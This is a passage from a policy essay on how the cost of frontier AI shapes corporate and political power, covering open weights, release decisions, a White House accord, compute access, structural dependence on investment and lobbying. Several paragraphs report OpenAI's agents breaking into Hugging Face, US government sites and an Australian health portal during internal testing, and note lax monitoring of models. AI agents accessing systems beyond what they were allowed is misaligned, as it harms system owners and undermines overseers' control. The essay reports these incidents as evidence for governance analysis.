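Open weights still weaken the power of those who pay for frontier AI. The private governance that Marciniak describes depends on customers needing the provider's service, and someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model does not need it. The provider cannot raise the price of that copy, alter it or take it back. Researchers can examine how the model works and publish what they find without asking permission, which serves Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding. A government can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a foreign company.

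People can also adapt an open-weight model to purposes its developer never considered. Seger reports that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Users can also turn to other suppliers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model. Competition between suppliers also lowers prices. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes the savings as incredible once an open-weight model can do a given task, though closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

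Access to good models may even affect political equality. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that one person, one vote assumes citizens bring roughly equal mental capacities to a decision. If some people have much better AI advisers than others, that assumption weakens, and people need good models to take part effectively in politics. On this view, open weights help citizens understand and argue about public decisions, including those about AI, as well as giving consumers a choice.

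But a downloaded model is of little use without hardware to run it. Lovén warns that when the public has no computing power, whoever owns the chips controls the ability to audit open-weight models. This is less of a problem for older capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough for consumer hardware were matching the frontier within a year. The largest open-weight models need much more computing power, so many people who are free to download them must still pay a company to run them.

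The developer also decides what to train, on which data, and whether to publish the result. Users can keep the models they have, but they cannot make a company release the next one. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Companies also change their minds about publishing models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2024 that open-source AI was the path forward. By April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model, though it said it would eventually publish versions of its next generation. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek published R1.

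Open weights also give people control over only their own copies. A job applicant who thinks a model is biased can modify it at home, but an employer may go on using the original to sort applications. Changing that takes a law, a court ruling or an agreement with the employer. Governance is largely about such cases, in which one person's use of AI affects somebody else, and downloading a model doesn't give the affected person a say in how others use it.

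### Who decides on a release

Seger objected that one company had decided for everyone by releasing Stable Diffusion. The objection is stronger for more capable models, because voters who later decide that a release was a mistake can punish the developer or ban some uses, but they can't recall every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

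Defenders of openness can reply that keeping a model closed is just as unilateral, because the company alone continues to decide who may use it. They can also point to defensive uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

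The reply shows that closed models are no more democratic than open ones, but not that publishing a model is democratic, because the people who bear the risks have no say in either case. A legislature could give them a say by setting conditions for release, and it might well permit open release for most models. The United States has done little of this. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of some closed frontier models for hacking risks, but reportedly leaves out open ones.

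Falling costs would make such conditions harder to enforce, because a regulator can watch the handful of companies able to spend $1 billion on a training run far more easily than everyone who can spend $37 million. Cheaper training would take some power away from today's leading developers, but much of it would go to other developers, and the public would have more companies and groups to oversee.

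## Decisions and information held inside companies

Spending on a frontier model gives a company power most directly by letting it make the first decisions about the model. The company chooses what to train, which dangers to accept and when to release the model, usually before any public body has examined it. It does not need to lobby for this power, because American law treats these as ordinary business decisions.

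### The decisions in a model's life

The table lists the decisions an American developer makes about a model, from its financing to its withdrawal, as of December 2026. Managers normally make each decision, and the last column lists those who could stop them.

| Stage | What the company decides | Who else can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | How much compute to buy or rent | The board; investors, lenders and suppliers, by withholding money or chips |
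| Design | Which abilities to aim for and which data to use | The board; courts, but only after the fact |
| Training | When to start the final run | The board; a cloud supplier, within its contract |
| Testing | Which dangers to look for and how much risk to accept | The board; outside evaluators can only warn |
| Internal use | Whether staff and automated agents may use the model before release | The board |
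| Release | When to sell access, and to whom | The board; the European Commission, for Europe only |
| Publishing the weights | Whether anyone may download the model | The board beforehand; nobody afterwards |
| Withdrawal | Whether to switch a model off after it causes harm | The board; courts and regulators, if the company broke a law |

A board of directors can refuse at every stage, but some boards are freer to do so than others. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and controls most of the votes, so he could vote out directors who defied him. Ordinary shareholders at these companies can sell their shares or vote against a director, but they do not vote on whether to start a training run.

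A cloud supplier has more leverage because a developer that rents its chips cannot train without them, but the supplier's interests are commercial. Google, Meta and SpaceX own their data centres, so they don't face even this check. Companies sometimes invite public comment. Microsoft's AI division opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment in September 2026, but the company wrote the draft and keeps the final decision.

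No American law requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. Governments still have the means to intervene in these decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe, but only once the model exists. Austin recounts that in the weeks before the White House lunch, President Trump threatened developers with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

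Companies would still make these decisions if models were cheap, because they own the models, but high costs may change how they decide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have bet on speed and that multi-year compute contracts commit companies to that pace. A developer that pauses must keep paying for chips while its rivals win its customers.

Some of the reporting on OpenAI fits this account. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times investigation that Görgen summarises. But on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms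 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Altman also put off listing the company's shares until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The earlier hurry may have been due as much to competition as to debt, and companies with cheap products also rush them out.

### Whether anyone can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to do so. Someone who may only warn, audit or publish has no control in this sense.

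The authors put three questions to every developer:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside reviews that choice, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI systems build new ones too quickly for people to check?

They accept an answer only if it names a decision-maker, a date and a number that others can measure, and either identifies a way to stop that someone has used or tested or admits that nobody has done so. They conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". They also claim, more broadly, that companies, investors and countries have arranged themselves so that nobody can say no.

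The companies' own documents support the conclusion about outsiders better than the broader claim, because they show that somebody inside each company had the authority to refuse to proceed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, the leaders decide, and the board may reverse their decision. OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that a board committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the decision to the chief executive and a designated officer, who had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead but did not need their consent.

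It is less clear that a refusal would last. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both documents are also voluntary, so the company that wrote each one can change it.

Neither document gives outsiders the power to stop a model. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent access equal to that of employees, and cited bank supervision as the example it was following. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that bank supervisors have three things these evaluators lack: pay that the bank cannot cut off, the ability to escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the ultimate power to act, by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Even these powers work only if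 supervisors use them. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The authors propose that each laboratory record who made every consequential decision and who challenged it beforehand, and publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A laboratory could start doing both on its own. They also propose a supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, who could halt a short list of actions, including starting a training run above a set amount of computation. This arrangement would require a contract between the laboratory and an outside body, and the authors think it would need a law to last.

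Nobody has tried these proposals at a frontier laboratory, and their proponents concede that theory does not establish that they would work. None of them depends on cheaper chips, so if they do work, contracts and laws could give outsiders a veto even while frontier AI stays as expensive as it is now.

### The White House commitment of September 2026

The White House responded to that summer's security failures by adopting a text that the head of one of the companies had drafted. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because it is Trump's preferred name for the technology. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

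In the one-page accord, the companies commit to setting up robust internal controls and monitoring each model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also commit to giving oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into computer systems. An independent external auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board is to review the internal and external auditors' reports. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board.

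Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. The text sets no penalties or timetable, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. One clause leaves room for turning the steps into law later. Another gives federal approval for regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. Austin points out that this approval meets one of the companies' main requests, since they had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to working together on safety.

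*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Five people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Zuckerberg was the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. These sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations reported the same account.

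Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. The signatories include the five developers with the most compute and the leading maker of AI chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, so the accord leaves out two of the largest suppliers of compute. No Chinese developer signed either. According to Görgen, the guests were about 20 executives and investors. Johnson also attended, but Congress never voted on the text.

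Whoever writes the first draft has some control over the agenda. The accord covers how companies should audit themselves, but not whether a public authority should see the results or whether anyone outside the companies should be able to stop a release. Voters might have put those questions first. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

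It is harder to say how much Zuckerberg changed the outcome. On the morning of the lunch, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology, and he might have refused to sign anything stricter. Zuckerberg's influence did not come from having a leading model, because Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. He had money and a seat beside the Speaker, which the head of a rich company in a cheaper industry might also have had. The government gave up none of its powers. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, disclosed that his agency was already investigating several signatories.

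### Who can study frontier models

Judging whether such promises mean anything requires people outside the companies who understand the models, and cost limits what those people can do. Ahmed and Wahed traced the research divide to 2012, when the use of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, grew unexpectedly. Large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities then increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while the presence of universities ranked 201 to 500 declined. The firms published more papers on their own, and when they worked with universities they mostly chose elite ones. Ahmed and Wahed estimated how participation would have developed without deep learning, to test whether it was the cause. They also analysed the wording of the papers, and the results suggested that compute was the reason for the gap.

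*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined which subjects academics still work on. Teams made up only of academics had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. More academics were working with models that companies had trained and published. Besiroglu and colleagues expected academics to scrutinise influential models less as a result, and they recommended publicly funded compute, outside audits and controlled access to company systems.

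The 2026 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index* attributes over 90% of notable models to industry. This figure measures who produces models, not who understands them. A university can study an open-weight model that it could never have trained, but it can't afford the roughly one billion dollars needed to repeat the experiment that produced a frontier model.

Marciniak observes that cloud credits and industrial partnerships give university researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but may also steer them towards topics that suit the provider's platform. In his view, universities need enough compute to test companies' claims without relying on those companies, but are not entitled to unlimited compute.

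### Evidence that only the company holds

Companies keep the records of what a model did in testing on their own machines, so more compute would not give outsiders access to them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got much more access than most outsiders when Anthropic shared internal data with it for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

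Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers accelerate. That may well be true, and if so, it would be a good reason not to publish the evidence. But the redaction leaves legislators with an important estimate and little of the evidence for it. They can decide whether to trust METR but cannot check its work, and METR will see such data again only if Anthropic agrees.

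The access was still useful. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an outsider could hardly have established from public information. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research, and the company itself judges whether that threshold has been reached. On 10 November it announced that it had, a judgment based on what it expected from future models.

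A regulator that relies on companies in this way risks regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that supervisors may have to get their information and expertise from the companies they supervise, and that outsiders find it hard to judge how well the supervisors do their job. Capture can happen without bribes or promises of jobs, because officials who learn about AI mainly from its developers are likely to absorb the developers' view of which dangers are serious and which rules are practical, even if they act in good faith.

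American politicians already cite the difficulty of the subject as a reason to hold back. While praising the companies' self-policing, Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to get into such complex models. Duball reports that Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. Neither remark is proof of capture. Trump also opposes limits because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and would have that motive even if his officials understood the models perfectly.

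Companies do not always know more than outsiders. OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. OpenAI's engineers also saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

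Even when a company knows about an incident, it may be slow to disclose it. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents alongside its new reporting protocol, but left this one out. Neither the delay nor the omission was related to the price of chips.

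### Early decisions, disclosure and private rules

Defenders of the companies can fairly argue that a model's design and price should be left to its maker, because private firms make the early decisions in every industry. A carmaker, for example, designs its cars without consulting voters, and the public comes in later through safety standards and lawsuits. The argument is poor when applied to testing, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI's internal training and evaluations. They did their damage without being released, so a rule that applied only at the point of sale would have come too late. Testing is more like research on dangerous viruses, which governments regulate in the laboratory.

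Laws might also reduce secrecy even if costs don't fall. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. A legislature could go further and let officials confidentially read the material METR read. Bank supervisors routinely see confidential records, and Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors would carry less weight if the regulator never released the material.

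High costs have forced some companies to disclose information they would otherwise have kept private. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus to raise money from the public, and about 80 of the 261 pages in the version that leaked in September described risks, including possible catastrophic or existential ones. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending on compute for the same reason. However, securities law exists to protect investors, so it requires companies to disclose what might affect the share price and may miss dangers that fall entirely on other people. Companies that raise money privately, as OpenAI was still doing in September, avoid most of these disclosure requirements.

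Defenders of private rules say that a few companies can reach agreement while a legislature is still debating. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a precedent from before the United States had a central bank, when New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house. It examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Supervision later became statutory. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, while Congress was at an impasse.

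But the clearing house could expel a bank, whereas Johnson did not say what "consequences" companies would face for breaking the accord. Microsoft and Amazon declined to join it. The self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up could in principle do better. The three have been discussing it since July and plan to launch it by early 2027, but a determined legislature could act at least as quickly. They have not yet shown that the body could punish a laboratory that funds it.

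## Governments' dependence on AI investment

A legislature with full legal power to regulate AI companies may still hold back because it wants their investment. This influence is called structural power, and it depends more directly on capital intensity than lobbying does. A governor who upsets the owner of a planned $38 billion data centre risks losing far more investment than one who upsets a small software firm.

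### How investors influence officials without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this kind of power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials can forbid companies to do many things but cannot order them to invest, so they offer inducements such as tax breaks, subsidies and roads. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's view that an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into giving business a privileged position.

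Blokland's own example is Tesla's car and battery factories in Brandenburg, a German state with an annual economic output of about €74 billion. Tesla planned to invest roughly €10 billion there. State and federal ministers welcomed Elon Musk in person, and the government offered a subsidy of €1.14 billion for the battery plant. But Brandenburg did not waive its environmental tests or its citizens' right to appeal. Tesla had meant to start production in July 2021 and could not open the factory until March 2022.

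In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom added that the punishment for disappointing business is automatic. Companies that expect lower profits invest less, people lose their jobs and the government loses support, although nobody set out to punish it. The sociologist Fred Block (1987), in *Revising State Theory*, reprinted an essay of 1977 that traces the steps:

1. Officials need tax revenue and public support, and they lose both when the economy shrinks.
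2. Private investors largely determine how much economic activity there is.
3. Each investor considers wages and markets, but also the political climate, including whether taxes will rise and whether agencies will interfere. Block calls the sum of these judgments "business confidence".
4. When confidence falls, investment falls too, and officials face lower revenue and angry voters.
5. Officials therefore avoid policies that might lower confidence and look for ones that encourage investment.

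Block regards lobbying and campaign gifts as secondary, "the icing on the cake". If he is right, a complete ban on corporate lobbying would leave much of the AI companies' influence in place. Workers can also withhold something the economy needs by going on strike, but they have to organise first, whereas investors can each decide separately to spend less.

A theory this sweeping is hard to square with the fact that governments regulate business. Block acknowledged that the state's role had grown throughout the twentieth century even though investors tend to dislike such growth, and he credited pressure from workers. Lindblom thought in 1977 that business was slowly losing its privileges. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) separates two versions of the theory. In the weak version, a government cannot divide national income between wages and profits however it likes, because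 companies stop investing if profits disappear. This version is hard to dispute, but it leaves governments plenty of room to act. In the strong version, any attempt to push wages above the market level leads to an investment strike and a downturn. Only something like the strong version would put AI companies beyond democratic control.

### Taxes that leave investment unchanged

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Przeworski and Wallerstein tested the theory with a formal model. They concluded that a government can maintain investment under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners if it uses the right taxes and transfers. The right tax applies to profits that owners take out of the business but not to profits they reinvest.

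A simple example shows why. A company has $100 of profit, which its owners can take now or invest for a year at a return of r. The government taxes whatever they take out at a rate of t. The owners receive one of two amounts:

taken out now = $100 × (1 − t)

invested and taken out next year = $100 × (1 + r) × (1 − t)

The tax reduces both amounts in the same proportion, so the reward for waiting is still r. An ordinary tax on all profits lowers that reward. If the government takes 40% of the $100 at once, the owners have $60 to invest. At a return of 10% they gain $6, pay $2.40 of it in tax and keep $3.60, a return of 6%, so some projects stop being worthwhile.

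The tax on withdrawn profits also deters investment if owners expect the rate to rise. The table assumes a return of 10% before tax.

| Tax rate this year | Expected rate next year | Taken out now | Invested, taken out next year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $80 | $88 | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | $80 | $66 | −17.5% |

In the last case, an investment would have to return more than 33% for owners to prefer it to taking the money immediately. Once the higher rate is in force and they expect it to last, investing pays 10% again. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore found that a policy that does no harm once in place can reduce investment while people await it. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) showed that companies' ability to move abroad tightens the limits on taxing capital only when investors expect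 taxes to rise.

American tax law already resembles the model's harmless tax in one respect. Companies can deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) explain in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. A higher but stable tax on profits should therefore do little to discourage a profitable company from buying chips with its own money. The rule is less helpful to a start-up that has no profits to deduct the cost from.

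The model also suggests that a government planning to tax AI companies should act quickly and persuade investors that no further increases will follow. Persuading them is difficult in a democracy, because voters can always elect someone who wants a higher rate.

Evidence from real governments supports the weak version better than the strong one. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) examines 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, especially during economic crises. But the effect was fairly small, and Swank concluded that governments had choices. No single industry in those economies was growing as fast as AI is now, so the pressure on governments could be greater today.

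### Tax breaks and public attention

Governments may use more of the choice they have when voters are watching. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business is most powerful when the public pays little attention. His main cases were rules on corporate takeovers, which few voters follow. Politicians gain nothing by fighting managers over such rules and tend to defer to the managers' expertise. When an issue becomes prominent, a politician can lose an election by siding with business.

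Tax exemptions for data centres used to be an obscure subject. In Texas, the cost of the sales tax exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to research by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had connected this cost with the closure of their schools. James Talarico called for an end to the exemption and won a seat in the US Senate. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after urging the sitting governor to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Georgia and Maine also elected governors who had called for a pause.

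These victories refute the claim that politicians dare not threaten AI investment, at least during campaigns. They are weaker evidence against Lindblom and Block, who wrote about people in office. Talarico will have no vote on a Texas tax, which the state legislature sets. Hinojosa will have to answer for the state's economy as soon as she becomes governor. Ruddock also points out that voters had many other concerns, including the price of groceries, so the candidates may have won for reasons unrelated to data centres.

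Public attention doesn't always weaken business. Voters who now resent the tax breaks would also notice if building sites closed and local people lost their jobs. Culpepper's argument therefore applies better to a tax exemption than to a recession, which no government can hide from voters.

It is also unclear how much the exemption did to bring data centres to Texas. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the state's grid operator connects new power projects in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the country. Developers might have come for the electricity even without the exemption. The exemption also does not prove structural power by itself, since legislators may have passed it because they favour low taxes or because lobbyists persuaded them. Comparing states that kept their exemptions with similar states that repealed them would provide better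 evidence.

### Growth and the November market fall

National officials have a good deal to lose if AI investment falls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). The contribution of this spending to economic growth depends on how much it increased from the year before. If it rose by 70%, the annual rate that Epoch AI found for five large companies' capital expenditure, the increase was about $280 billion, or 0.8% of GDP.

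The contribution to growth is smaller than that, because GDP counts only domestic production and much of the equipment is imported. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's up-front cost. If American companies imported all of it, the increase in spending would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to growth. The true figure is probably between 0.2 and 0.8 points, a rough range that leaves out data centres the companies build abroad and any extra spending by households whose shares have risen. A president would notice the loss of even half a point of growth, so the incentive Block describes is real. It gives officials a reason to be careful with AI companies, but hardly compels them to accept every demand.

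Falling share prices can warn officials before any investment has stopped. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked the fall partly to fear that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. The fall resembles the anticipation effect in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model because it came before the Democrats had taken control of Congress or passed any law.

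However, investors were also worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. The index had already dropped about 7% from its October record before that day, and investors had had a full trading day after election night to react to the results. The election may have contributed to that day's fall, but the timing does not show that it was the main cause.

Lower share prices are also different from lower investment. They matter more to companies that depend on outside money, and the high cost of frontier AI has made such companies common. Yet Anthropic went ahead with its first public sale of shares later that month. To show that the market fall had political effects, one would need to find officials who dropped a rule they wanted because of it. Such evidence is hard to find, since an official who expects trouble may never propose the rule.

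### Whether companies could build elsewhere

Companies can also warn that they will move their data centres to another state or country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that helps judge such threats. It estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years of operation in each of ten countries. An American site is estimated to be worth about $10 billion, and the table gives the estimated loss from several changes.

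| Change at an American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Loss of the immediate deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Losing the state tax incentives costs a company about as much as a seven-month delay. A company that already has permits and a power connection would therefore be unwise to leave over the tax if starting again elsewhere took a year. A threat to leave is more believable before the company has chosen a site, when two states may offer equally fast connections and only one offers a tax break. States could avoid bidding against each other by agreeing to end their exemptions together, although each would be tempted to break the agreement.

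Leaving the country is harder. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) 3.5% ahead, and losing state incentives would roughly double that lead. A typical American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the UAE, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The UAE estimates predate the war with Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and a long conflict would push the UAE down to sixth place, according to the study's calculations. The Gulf countries together generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States, so they could not take over most of the American build-out.

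A pause on construction would make companies' threats to leave more credible than a tax would. If it delayed American projects by a year, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the model's ranking, overtaken by Finland, Canada and India. Legislators who want money or safety commitments from the companies are therefore less likely to lose investment if they keep approvals quick and attach conditions to them. The authors similarly recommend faster reviews for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements, and they advise against subsidising an already lucrative industry.

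These figures are tentative because the model relies mainly on public data, assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country, and describes a site too small for training frontier models. A 5% rise in revenue would increase the site's value by about 8.5%, more than any change in the table would reduce it. This suggests that location matters less than either side tends to claim. Very large subsidies can still make a difference. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible data centre of this size more than half a billion dollars, at Indian taxpayers' expense.

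### The race with China

Governments also depend on AI developers because they want AI for their armed forces and intelligence services. A company can therefore warn that any rule that slows it down will help China, without having to threaten to leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar argument against a proposed national moratorium on data centres, which they say would let authoritarian competitors take the lead in AI.

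In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes where such reasoning could lead. Governments that fear their rivals and badly need growth exempt AI companies from ordinary laws. The companies then absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and can punish whole countries by cutting off their access to AI. Carvalho presents this scenario as an unlikely extreme. It also depends on advanced AI still needing large capital expenditure and on competitors struggling to catch up with the leaders, so cheaper frontier models would make it less likely.

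But a government that considers AI vital to its security has reason to control the companies as well as protect them. Carvalho notes that governments nationalised or took charge of factories during major wars. In the scenario, the AI companies become part of the security state. Voters might gain little from that, because security agencies work largely in secret.

The larger the American lead over China in AI, the more the United States can regulate without losing it. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 14%. China probably made no more than 4% as many AI chips as the United States that year. The lead is very large by these measures, but a Chinese model was only six or seven months behind the American frontier in cybersecurity skills. A safety test that delayed each release by a few weeks would use up a small part of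 that time, while a year's pause could use up all of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who argue against a moratorium, say that a close race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety and that a clear lead reduces this pressure. Their argument is therefore compatible with a good deal of regulation.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Governments outside the United States and China have less to bargain with. The European Union had under 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI chip sites in operation. Many of these governments are competing for data centres. Britain, for example, promises discounted electricity and faster planning approval in special zones. These governments hope for jobs and tax revenue, and also fear losing access to AI if a foreign government restricts exports or a company decides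 to serve other customers first.

A government that hosts a data centre can tax and inspect it, and can require companies to keep certain data in the country. But hosting the data centre does not give the government control of the models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft-built data centre in Kenya, which would remain largely foreign-operated. Models running there would also fall behind without regular updates from their developer.

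One suggestion is that countries with even a few per cent of the world's AI compute could gain influence like that of oil exporters if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. Nobody has tested this, and a small country that carried out the threat would probably deter future investors.

People in these countries face the danger that their own governments will weaken laws to please foreign companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues complain that the EU has often concentrated on regulating American firms instead of helping European competitors emerge. They advise European governments that want technology partnerships with the United States to show what they can offer. A voter who supports the EU's AI Act might reasonably see this as advice to give up some democratic control in return for investment.

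The EU can resist such pressure better than most governments because companies want its customers as well as its data centre sites. A developer that refused to obey European law could lose its business in 27 countries. Kenya has far fewer paying customers, so a developer that disliked its laws could leave without losing much revenue.

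## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

Lobbying and election spending are much better documented than structural power. American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter, and super PACs must disclose their donors and what they spend on each race. These records show how much AI companies spend on politics, while election results and new laws show some of what that spending achieved.

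### How much the companies spend

Of the six companies below, Meta spends the most on lobbying. The figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) and from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $13 million | January–June |
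| Google | about $6.5 million | January–June |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | January–June |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million | January–June |
| OpenAI | $2.2 million | January–June |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | April–June |

Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two sources must have used different counting methods.

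Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for these six companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

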